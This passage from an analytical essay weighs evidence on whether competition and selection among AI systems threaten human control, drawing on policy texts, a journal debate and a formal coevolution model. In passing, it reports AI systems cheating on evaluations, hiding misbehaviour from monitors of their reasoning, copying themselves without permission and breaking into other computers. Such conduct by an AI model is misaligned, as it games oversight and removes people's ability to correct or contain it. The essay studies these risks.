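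Even among researchers, MIRI's pessimism lost only some of its standing. In the FAR AI interviews, takeover was still the most common story of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Four respondents thought an extremely fast jump in capabilities was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Only two discussed whether the world would end up with one dominant AI or many, and both thought a single dominant AI was more likely. Researchers could object to MIRI's methods, tone and confidence and still agree with much of its view of the danger.

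### A second danger or a different one?

If selection arguments had gained by replacing MIRI's view, we would expect the people who revived them to be less worried than most about AI takeover. Hendrycks comes closest to offering a replacement, since his lecture contrasts the evolutionary outlook with the picture of one dominant AI with a flawed goal. But his Center for AI Safety also issued the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Bensinger and colleagues quote that statement in support of MIRI's case.

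Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence without a takeover, but a reader can accept this and still expect a takeover. Critch gives a 35% chance to an early loss of control and another 50% to a gradual decline. The 35% alone is several times what the median researcher gave in 2020 to all kinds of AI catastrophe combined.

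## Did governments' needs favour arguments about competition?

From 2023, ministers, civil servants and legislators were among AI safety researchers' readers, which may have changed the arguments researchers made. Governments have experience of regulating markets, negotiating over arms races and redesigning institutions, but not of working out what a superintelligence might want. Researchers who hoped to influence them therefore had good reason to talk about competition, even if they found selection arguments no more convincing than before. If this happened, official documents should have adopted the language of competition, and some of the researchers who revived selection arguments should have written for officials or worked with public funding.

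### How AI safety became government business

In November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the summit the first of its kind. The United States and China both joined the resulting declaration. On the second day a smaller group of governments met ten AI companies to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Summits in Seoul, Paris and India followed. Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial.

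Legislators were also working on AI risk. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, notes that the phrase "loss of control" now appears in that code, in California's Senate Bill 53 and in a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate. MIRI moved into policy during the same years.

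Hendrycks's paper came out seven months before the Bletchley summit, and Critch and Russell's taxonomy five months before it. Governments were already paying attention by then, as the taxonomy's many official sources show, so Critch and Russell may well have had officials in mind. But the summits, institutes and codes could have influenced only the later texts and how the earlier ones were received.

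### What official texts warn about

The table below counts words in four official texts, including titles and headings. The texts are the full Bletchley Declaration, the British Prime Minister's full statement of 30 November 2026, the EU code's appendix on systemic risks, and the executive summary of the latest International AI Safety Report.

| Words counted | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | EU code (2025) | International AI Safety Report (2026) | Prime Minister's statement (2026) |
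|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Misuse" or "malicious", in any form | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Words containing "cyber" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| "Control", meaning human control of AI | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| "Competition" or "race", between developers or countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Selection" or "gradual" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A word count misses paraphrases. In the statement, for example, the Prime Minister never uses the word "misuse" but wants AI kept away from "bad actors". On a close reading, a few passages in the texts come nearer to selection arguments, but none contains one.

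The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) traces the most serious dangers to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It comes closest to discussing competition when it remarks that investment in AI is accelerating.

Diplomacy may explain this omission. The signatories included the United States and China, and countries racing each other will not readily sign a statement that their race is dangerous. The omission is therefore weak evidence about what officials privately found persuasive.

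The EU code is more detailed. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control in terms of people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", in the singular. It mentions concentration of power only as an example of the other risks companies should consider. Collusion and conflict between AI systems appear in a long list of possible sources of risk.

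According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" over what to count as a systemic risk, and the first drafts had a wider list that included violations of fundamental rights. In this case, the policy process moved away from broader effects on society and towards a few dangers that can be traced to a particular model.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and is meant to summarise the science for policymakers. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), discusses eight risks. Four are forms of malicious use, which take up about 26 pages, compared with about eight for loss of control and seven for risks to human autonomy. The summary describes the autonomy risk mainly as affecting individuals, although it sounds like gradual disempowerment. People who rely on AI may think less critically or trust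 its output too readily, and some users of companion apps grow lonelier.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks. They treat this as an obstacle to risk management but don't list it as a separate risk. The summary uses the word "competition" once, for a contest in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in some real software.

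The report's summary leads with misuse, which is surprising because people who took slow or structural catastrophes seriously worked on the report. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belonged to its writing group, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who developed the idea of accumulative risk. Russell was a senior adviser and Hendrycks an informal reviewer. But the report was meant to assess evidence published before December 2025, and most of the experiments on selection among AI agents came later. A shortage of evidence could therefore explain the emphasis just as well as a lack of interest from the governments that asked for the report.

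### What worried the Prime Minister

Andy Burnham's statement has neither excuse. He was speaking for one government, and by then the experiments had appeared. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warns of AI systems that could build their successors without human control, and calls this a "dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20 countries to agree on four protections in 2027:

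- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

An economy could satisfy the first three while its companies handed one decision after another to obedient, well-tested AI systems. Burnham comes closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concern when he says elected governments must shape the future of AI, but he doesn't discuss how they might lose the ability to do so.

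His warning followed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". These concerns are about what a single developer's model will do and are much closer to the takeover scenario than to selection.

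By late 2026, officials clearly did not find this sort of danger too strange to work with, contrary to what the hypothesis assumed. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether developers could stop AI systems from escaping containment and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That month the opposition politician Ed Davey also raised a researcher's warning of catastrophe at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham, the prime minister, replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to keep people safe. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent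 AI*, an opinion piece for a political readership, had already called on the government to go much further.

Cyberattacks and escaped agents probably helped officials picture an AI system out of control. Burnham's statement came days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had made possible. Officials have seen no comparable case of a company or state losing out because it kept people in charge.

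### Competition as a reason to hurry

Governments often talk about competition in AI, but usually as something they must win. The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* paraphrases the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as arguing in April 2026 that the country had to build up its own AI sector or risk losing "the race for the future". Bostrom expected a country to behave this way if it feared that less cautious rivals would overtake it.

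A selection argument implies that such a government's own policy is part of the danger, which is awkward to tell a minister. A minister can more easily accept that a foreign hacker or a careless company might cause a disaster, because the minister can respond without giving up any growth.

Some people inside the industry have nevertheless taken an argument about competition to a government. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would establish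 common knowledge that such coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing it before the government got involved.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because competition explains why the signatories need a government. If each company could safely slow down by itself, the signatories could have written to their employers instead. Two months later, Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, gave officials a similar analysis that competing incentives make a slowdown unlikely.

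But a race argument, like the "competitive dynamics" risk in Saeri and colleagues' survey, is not a selection argument. Rushing could cause an accident or a takeover even if every company built the same kind of AI, which would leave selection no variation to act on. Selection could also do harm even if no company rushed.

The remedies also differ. An agreement to pause the training of new models would stop the race for as long as the pause lasted. But companies would still choose among existing models, and companies that delegated more decisions to them might still outgrow those that delegated fewer. So officials or company employees who complain about a race may help make selection arguments sound familiar without accepting them.

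### Public money and intended readers

The British government has paid for some research on how AI affects institutions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which covers the society that uses AI models as well as the models themselves. This was more than a year after Hendrycks's paper, so the grants can't have started the revival, but they were announced eight months before *Gradual Disempowerment* and may have encouraged related work. The sum is small. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the 2026 Budget put another £500 million, more than fifty times as much, into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

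Kulveit and colleagues use the phrase "systemic existential risks" in their subtitle. Frickel and Gross would expect a new movement to choose words that officials like, but officials use "systemic" in two quite different ways. Bengio and colleagues apply it to risks from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' meaning. In EU law, a systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a single model that helped someone make a nerve agent would pose one. The spread of the term through European regulation is therefore not evidence that governments wanted arguments about institutions.

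*Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, one of whom, Nora Ammann, had a post at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Ammann was also affiliated with Kulveit's research group in Prague, and the other five authors listed universities, research groups and non-governmental organisations. Her post at ARIA shows that the state was willing to employ someone with these interests, but not that it asked for the argument.

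Duvenaud's and Douglas's work on the international report is even weaker evidence of where the argument came from, because planning for that edition began in February 2025, a month after their paper appeared. If the two are causally linked, the paper more likely led to the appointments. The appointments would then be a sign of the argument's higher standing, and might bring it more readers.

The papers' descriptions of their intended readers give the hypothesis only limited support. Hendrycks was writing for a wide audience, which could include officials but was not limited to them. Kulveit and colleagues call for both technical research and new forms of governance, but they describe existing governance work, such as tests for autonomy and dangerous capabilities, as a response to other scenarios. On their account, then, policymakers in January 2025 mostly wanted the kinds of argument that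 Kulveit and colleagues were trying to move beyond.

They also emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, which would be a strange message to write for officials looking for a policy. They argue that governments may be unable to protect people's economic power, because companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence the state. Onwurah's letter shows that politicians do worry about such influence. In it, Onwurah asks how ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, could keep that role while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. But this was a question about one appointment, to which existing rules on conflicts of interest applied.

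Demand for arguments about competition may have been stronger just outside government, among the field's growing governance staff, who need subjects to write about and explanations of why voluntary promises fail. The four official texts provide no evidence on whether it was.

### No culprit, threshold or test

Selection arguments are also harder for officials to act on than the hypothesis implies. Regulators need a measurable threshold and an identifiable set of companies, as the EU code shows. Its safety rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting groups put the number of affected companies at between 5 and 15, few enough for an official to contact each one.

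Each company then identifies the risks "stemming from the model", estimates them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds protections and repeats the process. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most of the tests. The procedure works because it has a particular model to test and a company responsible for that model.

The purchasing agents from the earlier example would probably pass tests of individual agents. Each agent that orders without approval does what its owner wants, and the owner can change it or switch it off at any time. The share of such agents would still grow, but that growth is a property of the market, so no test of one agent could detect it.

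The size threshold could miss the problem too. The Llama model whose sales pitches became slightly more misleading in El and Zou's experiment has only 8 billion parameters. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. The original model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Small, cheap models like this one may be the ones that spread furthest.

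The British institute's work is similarly biased towards what can be tested. In one study it features, recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives loss of control its own heading under risk assessment, but puts effects on society under the general heading of "downstream impact assessment".

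But precision can't be the whole explanation. Apollo Research complains that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", yet the phrase appears in legislation. Officials can evidently adopt a vague idea if someone can attach it to a model and a developer. Rana and Singh complain that regulators can't tell when a deployment has become too evolvable, but further research might solve that problem.

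Governments also act on some problems that have no single culprit, such as climate change, where they can measure the carbon dioxide each company emits and tax it by the tonne. For selection among companies, the equivalent measurement might be the share of purchases, loans or hiring decisions that AI makes without anyone's approval. A national statistics office could collect this from a sample of firms each year and check whether those with a higher share grew faster. The EU code does a small part of this, since Samwald and colleagues want companies to consider trends in the adoption of their models when they identify risks, but it doesn't cover which traits those trends favour.

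## Which observations should have changed a careful reader's mind, and by how much?

The strongest rival to selection arguments is the view that people will domesticate AI systems. Someone who holds this view expects people to keep choosing which systems to copy, so they can agree that AI systems evolve and still expect them to grow more obedient with each generation. Evidence that would surprise this person is the most useful.

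### Docile by selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made a detailed version of this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, posted in November 2023, eight months after Hendrycks's paper. They accept that AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions but think Hendrycks then slips into a narrower meaning of "natural selection". Selfishness is common in the wild because selection there is blind, meaning nobody chooses the survivors. The Lewontin conditions hold equally well in a kennel, but breeders there kill dogs that attack people or keep them from breeding, so many breeds are meek.

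They describe the difference using Godfrey-Smith's 2009 idea that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Most computer viruses are only marginal cases, because they reproduce without varying. AI systems are unusual in other ways. Companies borrow features from one another, so traits spread between lineages as well as from parent to offspring, and engineers make large planned changes. Above all, people with some foresight choose which systems survive.

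"Domesticated" means only that people control reproduction, so domesticated AI need not be safe. An army could breed AI systems for killing, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and very dangerous if they reproduced without supervision and competed for money and computing power.

They doubt that ordinary commercial competition has the same effect. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to costly settlements that helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although its critics had predicted that competition would erode reactor safety.

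These examples show that competition can reward safety. But a plane crash is sudden and visible, and investigators can usually trace it to a company. Nobody could sue a company for contributing to a gradual loss of human influence, so the pressure that made flying safer might be missing.

The domestication argument has another gap, because human choice protects people only from traits that the choosers notice and care about. Boudry and Friederich take from Darwin a distinction between methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal in mind, and unconscious selection, in which people favour some animals or plants without planning to change the breed. The firms in the earlier purchasing example selected unconsciously. Each chose a faster agent, and together they made it normal to order without a person's approval. Breeders selecting for something else have also made crops poisonous by reactivating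 a dormant gene, as often happened with potatoes.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They find this close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. They say a truly Darwinian story would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively. But selection can spread a trait that it didn't create. If training occasionally produces a deceptive system by accident, as many people who expect a takeover believe, that accident supplies the variation, and selection would spread the deception if such systems were copied more than honest ones.

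### The exchange in PNAS

In their April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues distinguish between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. This distinction closely resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, but they find the comparison with farm animals much less reassuring. Breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect whether people stay in control, such as fur colour, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says will make them better at deceiving people and escaping control.

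Boudry first responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette on 19 May 2026. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, uses chess computers to answer the point about ability. People have selected these for strength for decades, and they now far surpass any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while a modern agent may have passwords, a budget and internet access.

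The two sides then disagree about who does the selecting. In passages Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that nobody centrally controls open-weight models. Users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify them cheaply, so the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that domestication rarely had central control either, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops through separate, often unconscious decisions. He thinks having many breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type, because different people want different things.

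Whether selection by many independent buyers produces diversity depends on the trait. Dog owners wanted different dogs, so dogs became diverse. But nearly every firm wants lower costs, so if careful checking costs money, thousands of independent firms could all select against it.

Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a product leaves its developer. A company may choose docile models, but the platforms that use them may favour those that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favour those best at attacking. Boudry accepts that this could cause harm, just as tobacco companies caused harm by designing cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes that harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

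He concedes more here than he seems to. A broad selection argument requires only that harmful traits spread regardless of what their designers intended, even if selection isn't blind. Cigarettes spread for decades although they killed many of the people who bought them. If AI products spread in a similar way, the broad argument may be right even if Hendrycks is wrong about selfish agents. Domestication is therefore a strong reply to the claim that AI systems will become selfish, but a much weaker one to the fear that companies and states will stop needing people.

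Boudry's best empirical point concerns deception, which on his evidence makes a model less likely to have descendants. He thinks language models mostly appear deceptive because they continue the stories people put them in, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI produces text that suits one. Whatever the cause, AI companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on alignment tests and that the pressure to release models has also encouraged companies to build better alignment tools.

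PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case in July with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They did not try to show that dangerous evolution had begun. They argued for precaution, on the grounds that the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, and made three points about how control might fail:

- As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.
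- A deceptive agent could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to replicate.
- In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws in other computers.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that precaution has downsides too. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine. He also noted that breeders had always judged animals by their visible traits, without understanding the genes behind them. That is a fair historical point, but a widely used AI model may have millions of users, so misjudging it could put far more people at risk than a farmer misjudging a dog.

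He also said that a model has nothing at stake when it deceives someone, because whether it gets propagated doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This would be true if developers ignored how people reacted to their models. But some training rewards whatever people approve of, as in El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches. Misleading claims that win approval then become more common in the next version of the model, even if the model has no goals.

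By the end, the two sides agreed on much. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He had earlier called it plausible that some AI systems would eventually go feral. He had also agreed with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to destroy them would favour the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems help hunt down feral ones. Müller and colleagues think the world is much closer to that point than he does.

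Boudry and Friederich, the two philosophers who developed the domestication argument, disagree about AI risk overall. In a forum post called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry describes Friederich as much more worried about it than he is himself. A reader can therefore accept everything in their joint paper without concluding that advanced AI will be safe.

### Can selection do harm without motives?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a deeper reason to expect docile AI. Living things must constantly repair and rebuild themselves or die. Through natural selection, they have evolved internal signals that steer them away from harm before it kills them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen argues that all values began with this need to stay alive, and that language models have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for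 resources because they don't maintain themselves and they take their goals from users' requests.

If he is right, this counts heavily against scenarios in which an AI seizes power for its own purposes, but much less against selection arguments. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market had no drives, yet the market filled with agents that needed few resources to run and were usually wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks described, although no agent was pursuing its own interests.

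Heylighen's account also explains how AI systems might acquire drives. Organisms have drives because natural selection eliminated those that failed to look after themselves. AI systems would face similar selection if they had to pay for their own computing power and disappeared when they couldn't. His argument therefore applies to AI systems that people maintain, the situation Boudry calls domestication.

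### When selection rewards helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which appeared in November, contains one of the most detailed formal models of the kind Tyler Cowen wanted. Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people, even though helping takes resources the systems could have used to make more copies of themselves.

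The model follows lineages, which are groups of AI systems that share a way of behaving and often the same weights and data centres. In each cycle of training and deployment, every system in a lineage either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people or spends everything on replication. Occasionally, with probability *p* per cycle, a shock such as a hardware failure or shutdown hits the whole lineage, and its systems then leave descendants only if they are restored. People restore a system that helped them with probability *s* and a system that didn't with probability 1 − *s*. A lineage may also be able to restore itself.

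Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times but protects it against shocks. This protection matters because growth multiplies, so a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses every copy ends with nothing. Selection can therefore favour some helpful behaviour even if that behaviour lowers the average number of copies.

If people restore systems after shocks but give no rewards at other times, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

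**share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) ÷ (2s − 1)**

Here *a* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. Selection favours never helping if the result is negative, and always helping if it is above 1.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that shocks come in 10% of cycles and that helping costs 20% of a system's resources.

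| How often people correctly restore helpful systems (s) | Capacity for self-restoration (a) | Share of helpful behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the lineage depends entirely on people, but people too often misjudge which systems deserve help. In the row above, people judge well, but the lineage no longer depends on them enough. Without other rewards, selection favours helpful behaviour only if AI systems depend enough on people and people can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones. Dependence still gives people some protection when selection favours too little help. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, they become more exposed to shocks as the human population shrinks. As the number of AI systems falls, they do less harm, which in the model keeps them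 from wiping people out.

People can do better by rewarding helpful systems in normal times as well. Selection favours helping at all times if (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of what a system normally produces. With *s* at 90%, a reward of 25% covers a cost of 20%. With *s* at 60%, covering the same cost takes a reward of 100%. Lo and Zhao point out that this condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's judgements in place of relatedness.

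Other results are less comforting. Judging AI systems carefully takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit from others' judgement, so careful judgement may die out. If evaluations are unreliable, very harsh penalties can favour systems that evade them. If AI systems can grow without people's help, selection may favour too little helpful behaviour for humanity to survive.

We can't use the model to estimate how likely any of this is, because nobody has measured its main quantities for real AI systems, and Lo and Zhao assume that AI activity harms people whenever it doesn't help them. But the model clarifies what the PNAS dispute is about. Boudry describes a world where people judge AI systems fairly well and AI systems can't sustain themselves, while Müller and colleagues fear that both conditions are weakening. The model could reasonably move a careful reader in either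 direction, depending on which condition they had overlooked.

### Three things to look for

The dispute suggests three observations that would distinguish selection arguments from domestication.

Rana and Singh propose assessing five properties of any AI agent system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether prompts, memories or tools persist between versions, whether it can produce variations, whether something selects among them, and whether it has access to the outside world. They also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records so that investigators could trace a trait's origin. If such records showed many agents whose copying no person had approved, they would seriously weaken the domestication view, in which people decide what gets copied. The self-copying experiments are a step towards such evidence, but Müller and colleagues accept that this behaviour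 did not result from evolution.

**Do unwanted traits spread even though developers try to remove them?** Flattery would be a good test. Suppose the average new model flatters users in 15% of conversations, down from 20% a year earlier, but people prefer the models that flatter most. If the rate across all conversations rose from 20% to 22% that year, selection by users would have outweighed the developers' efforts. These figures are invented, but researchers could collect real ones by testing each model and weighting the results by its usage. If both rates fell, that would be good evidence of domestication.

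Selection arguments imply that careful companies will usually lose customers, staff or investors to less careful ones. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is one chance to check this, although other market changes could easily hide the effect of a six-week delay. A comparison of many companies would be more convincing. It should include businesses that use AI, because the fear about institutions is that firms that keep people in charge will grow more slowly than firms that don't.

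None of these studies exists yet in a form that would settle the matter, so a reader has to rely on less direct evidence.

### How much each piece of evidence is worth

An observation can be good evidence for one of the three claims in a selection argument and irrelevant to another, so the table gives each observation a separate likelihood ratio for each claim. Ratios below 1 count against a claim.

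The ranges are editorial judgements, not measurements from any study, and another careful reader could defend different ones. In the first column, "operates" means that selection is strong enough to noticeably change which traits are common, because the Lewontin conditions alone are too easy to meet.

| Observation | Selection operates | It outweighs intentions | It favours harmful traits |
|---|---|---|---|
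| Customers can choose among several close rivals, and anyone can copy good open-weight models (2023–2026) | 2–4 | 1.1–1.4 | 1 |
| Accuracy collapses in a simulated market that charges for tokens (2026) | 1 | 1–1.1 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Most problems become slightly more common in models trained on an audience's approval (2025) | 1 | 1–1.2 | 1.1–1.4 |
| AI systems cheat, hide their cheating and break rules in pursuit of better scores (2025–2026) | 1 | 1.2–1.6 | 1–1.2 |
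| AI systems copy themselves without permission in tests (2025–2026) | 1–1.2 | 1.1–1.3 | 1 |
| Generosity spreads in some populations of competing agents (2024) | 1 | 1 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Developers retrain deceptive models, and newer models do better on alignment tests (up to 2026) | 1 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Anthropic delays its next model (2026) | 1 | 0.85–0.95 | 1 |
| **All rows multiplied together** | **2–4.8** | **0.7–3.3** | **0.7–2.0** |

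The market has the largest ratio in the table, but only for the first claim. If one company had stayed years ahead of everyone else, there would have been little to select among. The existence of rivals is almost no evidence either way about harm, because competition could reward honesty as easily as flattery. Open-weight models give some support to the second claim, since a developer can't correct copies that other people have downloaded.

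Pilgrim and colleagues built their experiment to satisfy the Lewontin conditions, so it would have satisfied them whether or not real markets do. It therefore gets a ratio of 1 for the first claim, though it can still show what happens when the conditions hold.

The experiment is more informative about harm. Nobody in it wanted wrong answers, and the experimenters controlled all the copying, but accuracy still collapsed because the market charged for longer answers and models do arithmetic better when they write more. This is a clear example of unconscious selection. The ratio stays low because Pilgrim and colleagues knew this about models when they chose arithmetic, so the collapse wasn't very surprising, and because their accuracy market had the opposite result.

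The ratio would be higher if similar links between traits turned out to be common. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a less expected one: training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Most companies limit or pay for tokens, so the pressure in the token market is also realistic, even if the market itself is not.

The row about cheating combines several findings, all of which suggest that attempts to remove a trait can fail. In one study that Lo and Zhao cite, developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and strong pressure of this kind taught the models to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop. The row also covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the ones that copied a teammate's accepted cheat. But these findings would be just as likely if the main danger were a takeover, so they give no reason to prefer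 selection arguments to that older worry.

Some results from the same experiments count against selection arguments. One model never copied an accepted cheat, and in the networks of agents, cheating did not carry over to the next problem. In El and Zou's study, one model's disinformation on social media fell after training. The ranges for those rows would be higher without these results.

### Evidence that should have lowered credence

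Retraining is the most important evidence against selection arguments. According to Boudry, companies have invariably tried to correct deceptive models, and scores on alignment tests have improved. Selection arguments would look much stronger if companies had noticed the deception and sold the models unchanged because customers didn't mind.

The weight a reader should give to the better scores depends on what the tests measure. Suppose the chance of seeing them is 90% if selection doesn't outweigh developers' intentions and 70% if it does. The second figure is still fairly high because developers would keep the models that passed the tests, including any that had only learned to look good. The reader would then multiply the odds that selection outweighs intentions by 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78. A reader who trusted the tests completely might replace the 70% with 45%, which gives a ratio of 0.5.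 One who thought the tests worthless would use a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Vallinder and Hughes's donor game is weaker evidence against the claim about harm. The same survival rule favoured generous agents in some populations and stingy ones in others, so competition doesn't always favour selfishness. But the experimenters let agents see how their partners had behaved, and generosity might have failed without that information.

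Anthropic's delay counts only slightly against the second claim. A company with a strong product can be cautious for six weeks without losing much, even in a market where cautious companies fall behind over several years. The delay would count for much more if Anthropic kept its position after repeated delays, or if its rivals copied the delays.

The safety records of aviation and nuclear energy aren't in the table because they were public long before anyone applied selection arguments to AI. A reader who first considers their relevance to AI when reading Boudry and Friederich should still become less confident in the claim about harm, but one who had already taken them into account should not count them again.

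### One race, counted three times

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each observation adds information that the others don't. Suppose a reader thinks a selection argument has a 20% chance of being true, then notices that AI companies are cutting prices, releasing models more often and complaining about pressure from rivals. The reader judges each of these observations to be twice as likely if the argument is true than if it is false.

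If the three signs are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, and credence rises to 67%. But all three may be signs of a single fact, that the companies are in a commercial race. Suppose a race always produces all three signs and nothing else does. If a race has an 80% chance of happening when the argument is true and a 40% chance when it is false, the three signs together have the same chances. Their combined ratio is then 2, and credence should rise only to 33%.

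Real cases usually fall in between. Price cuts might have a ratio of 2. More frequent releases might then have a ratio of 1.2 for a reader who already knows about the price cuts, and the complaints a ratio of 1.1 for a reader who knows about both. The combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 2.64, which raises credence from 20% to about 40%. To avoid double counting, a reader can ask how surprising each new sign would have been to someone who already knew about the earlier ones.

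The table has only one row for cheating because agents that fool a grader, hide what they did, or break into a computer to learn how they will be scored may all be showing the same effect of training, that they learned to pursue scores. If each behavior had its own row with a ratio of 1.4, the combined ratio would have been 2.7.

Müller and colleagues, whose team includes a leading evolutionary theorist, find it alarming that their intuitions and those of Hendrycks, an expert on AI safety, are "converging". But they did not reach these intuitions independently, because Hendrycks drew on the same evolutionary theory, and Müller and colleagues had read and cited his paper. Their agreement is still some evidence, because it shows that specialists in evolution find the reasoning sound.

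### From 20% to about 30%

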